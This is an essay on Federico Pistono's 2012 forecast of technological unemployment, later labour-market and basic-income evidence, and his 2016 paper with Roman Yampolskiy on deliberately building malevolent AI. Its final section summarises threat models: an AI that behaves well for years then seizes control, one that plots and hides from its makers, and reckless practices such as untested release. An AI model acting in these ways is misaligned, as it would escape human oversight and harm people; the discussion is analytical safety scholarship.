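# Federico Pistono on technological unemployment and malevolent AI

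## Who Pistono is, and why he argued in 2012 that machines would take most jobs

Federico Pistono is an Italian writer and entrepreneur. In his best-known work, the 2012 book *Robots Will Steal Your Job, But That's OK*, he argued that automation would displace most workers and that society could be better for it. The book is part of an old dispute about technological unemployment, the loss of jobs when machines or software take over paid work. Most economists expect such losses to be temporary, but Pistono thought that this time they would last. In 2016 he and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a paper on how someone might deliberately create a harmful AI.

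Pistono took a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Verona and then followed online courses in AI from Stanford, according to the podcaster Nikola Danaylov's *Federico Pistono* (2012). Around 2008 he helped to start the Zeitgeist Movement, an activist group that wants to replace money and markets with shared management of resources. In *Robots Will Steal Your Job, but That's OK*, a talk at TEDxVienna on 3 November 2012, he said his interest in automation began in those years. He was 26 when he gave the talk and had just studied at Singularity University, a technology school at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. By June 2014 he was running Esplori, an online learning start-up, according to the Basic Income Earth Network's *Federico Pistono, "Get ready, robots are going to steal your job"* (2014). Later he worked for another start-up, Hyperloop Transportation Technologies,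 which is developing trains that run in near-vacuum tubes, and he appeared on Italian television.

Reference works commonly date the book to 21 February 2012, which is too early. Pistono began it in October 2011, paid for it by crowdfunding and published it himself. In a preview essay, *Robots will steal your job, but that's okay*, he promised it for "later this year"; Danaylov still called it "upcoming" on 11 June, and in August readers could only order it in advance. By the Vienna talk in November he was presenting it as a finished work, so it probably came out in the early autumn. A second edition followed in January 2014, by BIEN's listing. Pistono also gave the text away online, and in 2016 he reposted it on the blogging site Steemit, starting with the introduction and first chapter in *Hi Steem community!*

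### The debate he entered

Fear of labour-saving machines is much older than computers. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because it might put hand knitters out of work, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Will Robots Take Our Jobs?* (2018). The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery in the 1810s for the same reason. Economists now use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving technology lowers total employment in the long run. The Aspen Institute's *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced* argues that if new technology cut the total number of jobs, nobody would still be employed after two centuries of it.

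The classical economists disagreed more than the name of the fallacy suggests. David Ricardo at first believed that machines enrich the community and so bring full employment at higher wages. The World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014) recounts that he withdrew this view in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles*, because he had come to think that machines could do workers real harm.

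Pistono drew on more recent authors. Jeremy Rifkin, an American social theorist, had predicted in *The End of Work* (1995) that information technology would eliminate tens of millions of jobs and push up unemployment worldwide. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that automation leads to structural unemployment, which persists after a recession because the economy no longer needs the work that the unemployed can do. The MIT economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee published *Race Against the Machine* in 2011. An extract published by WBUR (2012) compares a careful 2004 book on what computers could and could not do with Google's 2010 announcement of its self-driving car. The 2004 book had given driving as an example of work that would stay with people.

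Pistono accepts most of these diagnoses but disagrees about what to do. He thinks Rifkin got some details wrong but the outline almost prophetically right, and he names Ford as an inspiration. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted better schools, better incentives and more entrepreneurs, and Pistono objects that this treats the incentive system and human nature as fixed. He finds Ford's remedies unworkable and mostly undesirable. He thinks all of them were looking for ways to keep people in paid jobs, while he wanted to end the labour-for-income cycle, in which people must sell their labour to get the income they need to live. In the same chapter, he also concedes that the mainstream economists could be right and that he and his predecessors may have misunderstood some basic economics.

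### Doubling

Pistono begins his argument with a rule for anything that grows at a steady rate, which he gives in Chapter 3 of the book. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives the number of years it takes to double. The rule comes from solving (1 + r/100)^t = 2 for t, the time in years, which gives roughly 69.3/r when the growth rate r is small. A debt of $100,000 at 7% therefore doubles about every ten years and reaches about $800,000 in thirty. His other example is a glass in which bacteria double every minute and which is full after an hour. At minute 55 they occupy only 3.125% of the glass, since five doublings remain and 1/2⁵ is 1/32. Most of his audiences guessed between 50% and 90%.

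On stage in Vienna, Pistono told the audience that thirty ordinary steps would cross the stage, while thirty steps that each doubled in length would reach the Moon and come back, with enough left over to circle the Earth eight times. His figures are about right if the thirtieth step alone is 2³⁰ metres long, or about 1.07 million km. The return trip to the Moon takes some 769,000 km, and the remaining 305,000 km would circle the Earth 7.6 times. Adding up all thirty steps gives twice the distance of the thirtieth alone.

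In Chapter 4, Pistono applies the lesson to computing. He relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extended the curve back to the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. By Kurzweil's figures, computer speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time Pistono was writing. Pistono expected this to continue for at least thirty more years.

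Piero Scaruffi, a writer on cognitive science who reviewed the book in 2012, admired its breadth but doubted this foundation. In *Automation and Jobs in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, he points out that most successful inventions grow exponentially only for a while. The United States went from five radio stations in 1921 to 525 two years later, and from making 11,200 cars in 1903 to 1.5 million in 1916, before growth slowed. He adds that Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip, so it measures miniaturisation and not intelligence directly. This second objection is stronger, because doubling computing power does not double the tasks a machine can do, still less the jobs it replaces, and Pistono offers no way of converting one into the other.

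### Why narrow software would be enough

Pistono thinks ordinary programs that each do one thing well will transform employment, whether or not artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. By contrast, a writer in Mother Jones who defended much the same forecast in 2013 conceded that the whole case depended on machines becoming roughly as intelligent as humans fairly soon.

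In *Chapter 6*, Pistono apologises for the word "robots" in his title, because he expected software to come first. His example, borrowed from Ford, is that a radiologist is easier to automate than a housemaid. The radiologist trains for at least thirteen years, but the work consists of judging images that arrive from scanners in a standard form. A housemaid needs no formal education, yet a robot doing the same work would have to climb stairs, recognise thousands of objects and grip each with the right force, for less than $15 an hour. Once a program has learned to do a job, it can also be copied, whereas each new doctor has to train from the beginning.

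Pistono's argument does not assume AGI, which makes its premise more plausible but makes it harder to show that machines will take most jobs. A program that takes over some of the tasks in a job leaves a person doing the rest. There is also work that narrow machines cannot yet do, which displaced workers could move into. Pistono therefore has to show that they will be unable to make that move, and he tries to do so in the rest of his argument.

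### Old occupations and small firms

The attempt rests largely on two tables. One lists the 34 occupations that each employed at least a million Americans and together made up 45.58% of a workforce of 139 million. They include cashiers, drivers, secretaries and retail staff, and nearly all of them existed fifty years earlier. Software engineering is the exception, with just over a million people, or 0.74% of the workforce. In the preview essay, he had counted no new occupations at all. He asks where the large new occupations are if technology creates work as fast as it destroys it.

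The other table ranks companies by revenue per employee, from $60,000 at McDonald's to $1.42 million at Facebook. In Vienna, Pistono made the same point by comparing two photography firms. Kodak employed 145,000 people in 1984 and went bankrupt in 2012. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion that same year.

People who lost routine jobs in the past could find others at places like Walmart, Pistono writes, but if Walmart automates, its competitors must do the same to survive. The new jobs require education and flexibility that most workers never got from schools designed for an industrial age, and by the time they retrain, the technology has moved on. He foresees unemployment of 30% or 40%, at which point the economy collapses.

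The tables don't support so strong a conclusion. A cut-off of one million workers is almost bound to hide new occupations, because new kinds of work start small and statisticians often file them under old headings. The list also leaves out more than half of the workforce, some 75 million people. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues, tracked new work directly, through the job titles added to the US census's indexes over the decades. It estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940.

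Revenue per employee is an even weaker guide, because it depends on how much a firm buys from others and how much capital each worker uses. Energy companies had the highest average of any sector in 2016, at $1.78 million according to Business Standard, and oil drilling long predates digital technology. Facebook had 3,000 employees in Pistono's table. Fox Business's *These tech companies make the highest profit per employee, survey finds* later put the number at 25,105, so a company can keep a very high ratio while employing eight times as many people. Instagram's 13 employees depended on phones, networks and data centres that other companies staffed, whereas Kodak made its own film and cameras.

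In the Vienna talk, Pistono says that 3.6 million Americans drive for a living and mistakenly calls this 2.6% of the population. It is 2.6% of people in work. Replacing all of these drivers would be a serious social problem, but it would still leave unemployment far below 30%.

### A recession or a trend?

Pistono wrote in the aftermath of the worst recession since the 1930s, and his evidence that a crisis of technological unemployment had already begun comes from those years. He cites official unemployment of 9.1% in July 2011 and a broader rate of 16.1% that includes discouraged and involuntary part-time workers. He also cites the share of the population in work, which at 58.1% was the lowest in nearly three decades. Employment fell between 2000 and 2010, but the decade ended in a financial crash that by his own account destroyed 12.3 million jobs, and the population was ageing throughout,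 which lowers the share in work regardless of automation.

Later figures help separate these causes. At the end of 2025, the share of American adults in work was still just under 60%, barely above the level that alarmed Pistono. But among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are retired, it had risen from about 75% in 2010 to nearly 81%. The recession therefore explains much of the low employment that looked structural in 2011, and the aging of the population explains most of the rest.

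Scaruffi (2018), in *Jobs in the Age of the Robot*, blames the layoffs of the period on causes other than machines. He puts first the opening of the world economy after 1991, when companies moved millions of jobs to Asia in search of cheap labour. He adds rigid labour laws in Europe and a century of management science that taught companies to run with fewer people. Japan and Germany use industrial robots heavily and have low unemployment. Of the ten American companies that cut the most jobs in early 2016, five were in the oil business, where prices had collapsed.

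This is a good case against automation as the main cause of job losses, though not all of it supports that conclusion. Scaruffi still counts a job that moves from Michigan to China as a job, which is fair when counting jobs worldwide but doesn't help the worker in Michigan. He attributes Walmart's layoffs to competition from online shops, but that is another way technology displaces labour. His strongest evidence is that the economy absorbed large losses of this kind. By his own rough estimate, the web wiped out tens of millions of jobs in shops, post offices and newspapers, yet US unemployment was lower in 2017 (4.4%) than in 1994 (6.1%).

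### How displaced workers find other work

Steven Rattner, a financier and former adviser to the Obama administration, gives economists' usual explanation of that absorption in a passage reproduced on the blog Jabberwocking: higher productivity makes goods cheaper and wages higher, people spend the difference, and meeting the extra demand takes more workers. People spend some of that money on the products of the automated trade itself, but if a machine halves the labour in each shirt, shirtmakers keep their jobs only if sales double. More often, people spend it on other things, such as restaurants, health care or things that nobody sold before.

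The last step is not guaranteed, because extra demand creates jobs only if people, and not machines, do the extra work, and we can't prove from history that they always will. Pistono's better point is that new jobs may come too late. If they take thirty years to appear, they will be little help to a driver who is now fifty. That point depends on facts, some of which Michael Handel checked in a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He tracked employment from 1999 onwards in the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as doomed. He found little sign that job losses had sped up or that the arrival of modern AI had changed the earlier trends.

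### The forecast against the record

Pistono made forecasts for two periods, the next five to ten years and the next fifty or so. The first period ended between 2017 and 2022, and his employment forecast for it was wrong. Except during the 2020 pandemic, US unemployment was below 5% for most of those years. At the end of 2025 it was about 4.4%, and about 164 million people were employed, compared with 139 million in his table.

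Pistono predicted the technology much better than its consequences. Scaruffi was right to be sceptical about job losses, but in 2012 he thought there had been virtually no progress towards a machine that could cross a street without a traffic light, and guessed that one able to read a novel might be 50 or 100 years away. Chatbots can now read and discuss whole novels, and driverless cars handle unmarked crossings every day.

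Those cars also show how long it can take for a working machine to replace workers. Pistono told his audience in 2012 that Google's car was already better than any human driver and never crashed, though it still travelled with a person ready to take the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 it had a few thousand cars in a handful of American cities, while more than two million Americans drove heavy trucks for a living. Software also reads many kinds of medical scan well, yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, and cheaper scan-reading can lead to more scans. Pistono had quoted Ford's warning that liability for mistakes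 would slow adoption, but only in an endnote.

The best evidence for Pistono's argument comes from one of the economists whose work he started from. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In software engineering, the one large new occupation in Pistono's table, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was down by nearly a fifth from its peak.

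Other researchers have found almost no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%. Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during the spread of computers and the internet. Both sets of findings can be true, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a firm that stops hiring beginners barely changes the averages for all workers. Rising interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after 2022 may also explain some of the fall among the young. Companies' own explanations are a poor guide. In a July 2026 discussion at the Carnegie Endowment, a speaker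 noted that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accuses many companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they wanted for other reasons.

All of these studies rely on data from 2025 or earlier, and the systems have improved a great deal since. The fifty-year forecast, which runs to around 2062, may also depend on a kind of machine that Pistono thought unnecessary. He expected narrow programs to be enough, but for a decade they were not, because people moved to work the programs could not do. Software that learns new work as quickly as people do could take those jobs too, and the fifty-year forecast could then come true.

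## What he proposed: less work, less consumption and a basic income

Pistono thinks job loss can be "OK" because he sees a job as only one way of getting the things that make life good. In Vienna, he illustrated this with two possible futures that have the same exponentially improving technology and limited natural resources. In one, society still depends on economic growth and the labour-for-income cycle, and he expects it to end in mass unemployment, runaway climate change, starvation and violence. In the other, people give up both and use machines to work less. They share designs freely, build things for themselves and live in communities that meet many of their own needs.

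The reassurance in his title therefore depends on social reform. In a question session on Reddit, Pistono predicted that without it, automation would create robber barons and the middle class would disappear.

A country could give up either growth or the labour-for-income cycle and keep the other, though Pistono treats them as a pair. Giving up growth alone would worsen a shortage of jobs. If output stays fixed while output per hour rises by 2% a year, then after 35 years, by Pistono's rule of 70, the economy needs only half as many hours of work. Unless everyone works shorter hours or has some income besides wages, many people would have nothing to live on. Pistono's happier future therefore depends on where people's income would come from, and in 2012 he had no settled answer.

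### Whether people need jobs to be happy

In the second part of the book, Pistono accepts that people without jobs tend to be lonely and unhappy, and that they stay miserable even when they receive unemployment pay, according to a blogger's chapter-by-chapter review, *"Robots Will Steal Your Job ..." by Federico Pistono*. But he argues that work makes people happy because it gives them things such as independence, a sense of doing some good, and flow. Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full absorption in a task that matches one's skill, neither so easy that it is boring nor so hard that it causes anxiety. Somebody who carves wood as a hobby can find flow without earning anything, so Pistono concludes that paid work helps people find flow and purpose but isn't necessary for either.

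His evidence for this is thin. He notes that self-employed people are happier even when they earn less, which suggests that independence matters but not that people can do without work. He also compares countries, using a chart described in the notes to the audiobook *Robots Will Steal Your Job* (2019). It plots the share of people who were "thriving" in Gallup's World Poll of 2005–2009 against average working hours, and Pistono takes it to show that people who work less are happier. The blogger objects that Germans work fewer hours than Danes yet come out only half as happy. Working hours also tend to fall as countries get richer, so the chart may partly show the effect of income.

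In Vienna, Pistono said that 80% of people hate their jobs and credited the figure to Deloitte's Shift Index. Deloitte measured how many workers feel passionate about their work, and people can lack passion for a job without hating it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of American workers, about half said they were extremely or very satisfied with their jobs, and only about one in eight said they were dissatisfied.

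Research that follows the same people over time is more useful here. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that unemployment lowered German men's life satisfaction by far more than the lost income could explain. Replacing the income would leave most of the harm in place. But some of that harm seems to be shame. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, because they still had no work but were no longer expected to have any. If most people had no job, the shame might fade in the same way, and Pistono's proposal depends on that.

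A field experiment in Bangladesh is less encouraging for Pistono. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps where there was very little work. They gave some refugees a paid job for two months and gave others about the same amount of money without requiring work. The job improved mental well-being much more than the money alone did, and two-thirds of those who had it were willing to continue for a while without pay. People with more to do might need a job less. But money and free time were not enough in the camps, so Pistono has to show that people would find other activities that improve their well-being as the job did.

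Csikszentmihalyi's own research gives some reason to doubt that they would. In 1989 he and Judith LeFevre published a study of 78 workers who carried pagers for a week and noted what they were doing and feeling whenever the pager went off. The workers were in flow more than three times as often at work as in their leisure time, yet at work they more often wished they were doing something else. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher discusses this "paradox of work" and the worry that people are bad at recognising what causes flow. A job supplies goals, deadlines and other people's reactions, which most people don't arrange for themselves in their free time.

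Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that the end of work can be a good thing, but in an earlier paper, *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, he raises a difficulty that Pistono does not address. Machines that can do people's jobs will probably also outdo them at science and much else that gives a life meaning. Someone who leaves an office job to look for a cure for a disease may find that a machine has already discovered one. Danaher thinks people could limit this threat by using technology to extend their own abilities instead of handing tasks over to it entirely. Games, friendship and crafts are safer, because much of their value lies in doing them. Some people would also miss work more than others. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, argues that the link between work and meaning varies widely between workers and has changed over time.

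### Whether people need more money

Pistono's case for consuming less relies on research into income and happiness. In the 1970s the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness did not rise as the country grew richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008, using data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and saw no income at which the gain stopped.

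Pistono lists their paper in his references and addresses the disagreement by separating two kinds of happiness. Life satisfaction is how people judge their lives, and emotional well-being is how they feel from day to day. He accepts that more money keeps raising life satisfaction but thinks it stops raising emotional well-being. In a 2010 study, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had put that stopping point at about $75,000 a year.

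Later research has overturned most of this second claim. Matthew Killingsworth, a psychologist, used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and in 2021 he reported that their mood kept improving with income well above $75,000. He and Kahneman then reanalysed the data, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found that mood levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so, at about $100,000, and kept improving with income for everyone else.

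The gains do get smaller as income rises, because well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Suppose a government moves $10,000 from someone who has $200,000 to someone who has $20,000. The logarithm of the poorer person's income rises by ln(30/20), or 0.41, and the richer person's falls by ln(200/190), or 0.05. If income causes the difference in well-being, the gain is about eight times the loss. This fits Pistono's further claim that people fare worse in unequal countries, but it is a better argument for redistribution than for everyone consuming less.

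### Advice for households

The third part of the book is mostly about what readers can do for themselves. Pistono tells them to need less, take free online courses, grow some of their food, eat less meat, save energy and give up the car. He also wants them to support open-source projects, which publish their designs for anyone to use. One of his models is Marcin Jakubowski, who is designing a set of 50 machines that a community could build from local materials to start a modern economy.

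Pistono also recommends self-employment and a working week of 21 hours. A reviewer in The Gloria Sirens (*Looking for Hope*, 2018) found the number oddly specific. The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, had proposed it in 2010 because it was close to the average time spent in paid work by all Britons of working age, including those without jobs. Sharing out the work would employ more people, but unless hourly wages rose, it would nearly halve the pay of anyone now working 40 hours. Experiments with a shorter week usually avoid this problem by keeping pay the same. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues reported in 2025 on 141 organisations that tried a four-day week at full pay for six months. Their staff became less burnt out and more satisfied with their jobs, unlike staff at 12 companies that kept their old hours.

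The savings Pistono promises are small compared with a lost wage. One package of energy improvements in the book costs $1,320 and saves $1,136 a year, which is an excellent return but only 2.8% of a $40,000 salary. Pistono uses that salary in another example, in which someone who earns $40,000 and lives on $30,000 feels rich because of the money left over, but someone who has lost the salary has no such surplus.

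The reviewer for the Socialist Standard (2013), a British socialist magazine, called Pistono's solutions "frankly laughable", because insulating a house and growing food are no use to people who own neither a house nor land. The blogger adds that the larger home improvements cost between $20,000 and $70,000 and that tenants have little reason to make them. The Gloria Sirens reviewer complains that Pistono describes a system stacked against ordinary people and then leaves each of them responsible for their own happiness. For these reasons, the advice fails as a response to mass unemployment, though it is more useful to people who still have a decent income and want to save before they lose it.

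If millions of households followed his advice and cut their spending at once, they might even bring on the job losses sooner. New jobs for displaced workers depend on other people's spending, so cutbacks on that scale would leave fewer jobs to move into while most people still lived on wages.

Mike Shedlock, an American financial blogger, was more worried about Pistono's optimistic outcome. In MishTalk's *You Are About to Become Obsolete; Perhaps You Already Are*, he asks what happens if Pistono is "half-right" and the jobs disappear but the robots don't provide for everyone. Shedlock had seen only the first part of the book and two videos, and he wrongly says Pistono assumes infinite resources, but his question is still a good one. Cheap production helps only people who have some claim on what the machines make, and a person with no wage, shares or land has none. A basic income would give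 them a claim, but Pistono's household advice does not.

### How he came round to basic income

Pistono took some time to adopt basic income. In his preview essay of February 2012, he mentioned paying everyone about $1,000 a month, but he did not endorse it and said that governments were broke. The Socialist Standard's reviewer found thrift to be the only remedy in the first edition. BIEN lists basic income as one of the solutions discussed in the second edition, published in January 2014. It cannot be prominent there, because no section heading in the later audiobook mentions it, and the Gloria Sirens reviewer looked for it in 2018 and was disappointed.

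By June 2014 Pistono was recommending an unconditional basic income. In an article for CNBC, summarised by BIEN, he listed it among the policies governments could adopt, along with tax reform, smaller government and support for start-ups. A basic income can be compatible with smaller government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that some libertarians hope it could replace means-tested welfare. In New Scientist, Pistono argued that it would get rid of outdated benefits and simplify bureaucracy.

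Pistono was more cautious in *Basic Income and Other Ways to Fix Capitalism*, a talk he gave in Haarlem, in the Netherlands, on 16 September 2015 (date from BIEN, 2016). He warned that scrapping social programmes could lead governments to privatise health care, with worse results at higher prices. He also asked what would stop landlords from raising rents by the full €1,000 if every tenant received €1,000 a month. Competition would stop most of them, since a landlord who could take all of a tenant's extra income would already be taking every pay rise. But the worry is partly right, because rents would probably go up where housing is scarce.

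Pistono told the same audience that the evidence was too thin to settle the question either way. He expected Swiss voters to reject a basic income because nobody had studied it properly. More than three-quarters voted against it in 2016, according to Nicholson in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. Pistono told Daniel Faggella in an interview, *Conscious Evolution of an Economic Social Contract*, that introducing it everywhere overnight might be disastrous. In a speech at NASA Ames, which Haleavy reported in *In the End, Evidence Is All That Matters*, he said he could make several arguments for a basic income and be wrong on all of them.

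### What cash trials have found

Pistono said in Haarlem that researchers had run experiments in 14 countries, but that only three had tested a truly unconditional income and only two of those had involved more than 1,000 people. He got some details of these two wrong. The Canadian one, Mincome, ran in the 1970s in the town of Dauphin and elsewhere in Manitoba. It paid families less as their earnings rose, so it was not an unconditional income. Pistono said that people there worked just as much, apart from new mothers and young men who stayed at school. But in 2017 David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that the share of people in Dauphin's labour market had fallen by about 11 percentage points. There is better evidence for the drop in hospital visits that Pistono mentions.

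In the Indian experiment, about 6,000 villagers received roughly $4 a month. Pistono says that this was 40% of what they needed to subsist, that more girls went to school and that recipients were three times as likely to start a business. He says the experiment lasted three years, though he told Faggella 18 months. People who cannot afford a goat or a sewing machine may well work more when they get some cash, but that is weak evidence of how an office worker in Milan who has lost a job to software would respond.

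He asked for trials with at least 10,000 people and a control group that would pay recipients about half the median income, without conditions, for more than two years. The charity GiveDirectly has come closest in size, with a project in Kenya that has paid some 23,000 people in 195 villages. It promised each adult in some of the villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that after two years recipients were not working less overall, though many had moved from wage work to running their own businesses.

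The strongest American evidence comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that the larger payment cut the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' yearly income was about $1,500 lower than the control group's. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

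A German trial had better results. From 2021 to 2024, the association Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month, and researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research and elsewhere compared them with a much larger control group. In 2025 they reported that recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the control group, and were more satisfied with their lives. The recipients were all between 21 and 40, lived alone and had middle incomes, so the findings may not apply to parents or older workers.

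These results are evidence against the fear that people would stop working as soon as they had a small income. Work fell modestly in the United States, and the German researchers found no fall. But the recipients lived in economies with plenty of jobs, so they could turn down bad work or take a break and find other work later. Most people around them also had jobs. If machines did most of the work, a basic income might be all that many people had, and $1,000 a month is very little to live on in the United States. A larger trial would have the same limitation unless it took place somewhere already short of jobs.

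The money in such trials also comes from outside, so they do not test the taxes that a national scheme would need. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion before any savings on other benefits. The federal government spent roughly $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025. The net cost would be smaller, because someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off, but the government would still have to collect the money first.

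More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from personal income tax and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If machines took most of the jobs, the government would lose much of this revenue just as people came to depend on a basic income. The economy might be no poorer, but more of its income would go to the owners of the machines, and the government would have to tax those owners instead. Jason Stockwood, a British minister, has suggested taxing technology companies to fund a basic income, according to Fortune (2026). In Haarlem, Pistono called for detailed studies of how to finance one but did not say whom he would tax.

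## The 2016 paper with Roman Yampolskiy on deliberately harmful AI

In May 2016, Pistono published *Unethical Research* with Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety and computer security at the University of Louisville. The paper gives general guidelines for creating a "malevolent" AI. They hoped safety researchers would learn from it what to guard against, much as security experts learn from published software flaws. Hundreds of papers had proposed ways to build a safe machine, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of none on how somebody might deliberately build a harmful one.

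The paper is a short conceptual essay. Pistono and Yampolskiy ran no experiment and designed no system. They say they left out any non-obvious detail that would help a wrongdoer and would take a long time to fix.

### Malice and mistakes

They divide the routes to a harmful AI into unintentional ones, such as a programming error or a badly chosen goal, and intentional ones. The division builds on Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which sorts dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and by whether it happened before or after release. These are some of his examples:

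| Cause | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds an autonomous weapon | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical system |
| By mistake | A designer sets goals that ignore human safety | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers run an AI they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops its own goals | A system behaves well for years, then seizes control |

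Some of these are far-fetched, but other researchers have built on the scheme. Peter Slattery and colleagues used it as the starting point for their own classification by cause in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of published AI risks. They put using a chatbot to write fake news for political gain under "on purpose, after release".

Yampolskiy ranks deliberate malice as the worst danger because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. This argument is about the worst case, but the expected harm also depends on how many malicious people could build a capable system. So far the most capable systems come from a few rich companies that lose customers when their products hurt people. He has a better argument against sceptics who say that the side effects safety researchers fear may never appear in real systems. Even if they are right, their objection doesn't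 apply to a system that somebody built to do harm.

### Who might want one

Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people or organizations that might deliberately create harmful AI: armed forces, governments, corporations, villains who want to rule the world, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, suicidal people, psychopaths who want fame, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who want to protect their funding. They write that it is important to understand how common such attempts will be, but give no estimate.

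Most of these actors want to gain something, so they need an AI that obeys them, but a cult that wants the world to end could use one that obeys nobody. The risk deniers mean no harm, but they would build a system carelessly to prove that there was nothing to fear.

The paper underestimates how hard it is to make an AI obey. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable AI pursues exactly the goals its maker chose. A dictator who wanted to rule through a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would have to solve that problem too. If he failed, the system might disregard his interests as much as those of his subjects.

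Pistono and Yampolskiy do not address this difficulty when they imagine a ready-made superintelligence to which the owner can "just add your own goals". They rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If Bostrom is right, greater intelligence alone would not make an AI kind. But his thesis is about which minds are possible, and it gives no reason to think that a malicious person could build an AI with the goals they chose.

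### What "malevolent" means

Pistono and Yampolskiy say at the start that they will examine malicious design, but their definitions cover much more. They describe an unfriendly AI as an AGI that has a negative effect on humanity, and add that it need not be hostile, only neutral to human needs. A well-meaning engineer could build such a system by accident. In the later scenarios, the AI itself is malicious, plotting and hiding without its maker's involvement.

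These differences matter because the police can look for a person who plans harm, but they can't stop an accident that way. Only better engineering would help with a system that is indifferent to people. In his taxonomy, Yampolskiy adds that whether an AI is called malevolent depends on who is judging it. An AI that the Islamic State built to enforce its version of religious law would look malevolent in the West, and the Islamic State would think the same of a Western AI built to enforce liberal democracy.

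### Inverting the safety advice

Pistono and Yampolskiy take the precautions that safety researchers recommend and consider what would follow from doing the opposite. The resulting practices include releasing a system onto the internet without testing it, giving it unlimited access to personal data, setting it goals without thinking about side effects, and putting it in charge of critical infrastructure. They attribute these practices to designers who are "ill-informed but not purposefully malevolent", so even the practical core of the paper is mostly about carelessness.

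Inverting safety advice works less well than it seems to. Leaving out a necessary precaution makes a system unsafe, but it doesn't follow that the system will do harm, let alone the harm a malicious builder intends. An untested AI may fail to work at all. The method therefore produces a list of ways to raise the risk, which a reader could also get from the safety advice itself.

### A world board for AI research

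Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss two conditions at greater length, the lack of oversight by qualified experts and secrecy. To provide oversight, they want a global board of AI experts to review every research proposal and decide whether it concerns ordinary AI or might lead to AGI. They compare this with the bans and limits on human cloning and biochemical weapons. Yampolskiy had already argued in 2013 that AGI research was unethical because AGI could make people unnecessary and might itself be able to suffer.

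Pistono and Yampolskiy think such a board would slow the research but be very unlikely to stop it. They also expect at least one country to stay outside the treaty. How much that matters depends on the resources needed to build AGI. Training a leading model now requires enormous data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers, so a small country could not easily host such a project unnoticed. If later methods need far less computing power, even one country outside the treaty would be a much more serious problem.

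The board would also have trouble with its main task of separating ordinary AI from work that leads to AGI. Companies sell general-purpose models as everyday software while developing those same models towards AGI.

As of December 2026, no such board exists. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which can report on AI but cannot approve or forbid anything. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but only for models they offer in Europe.

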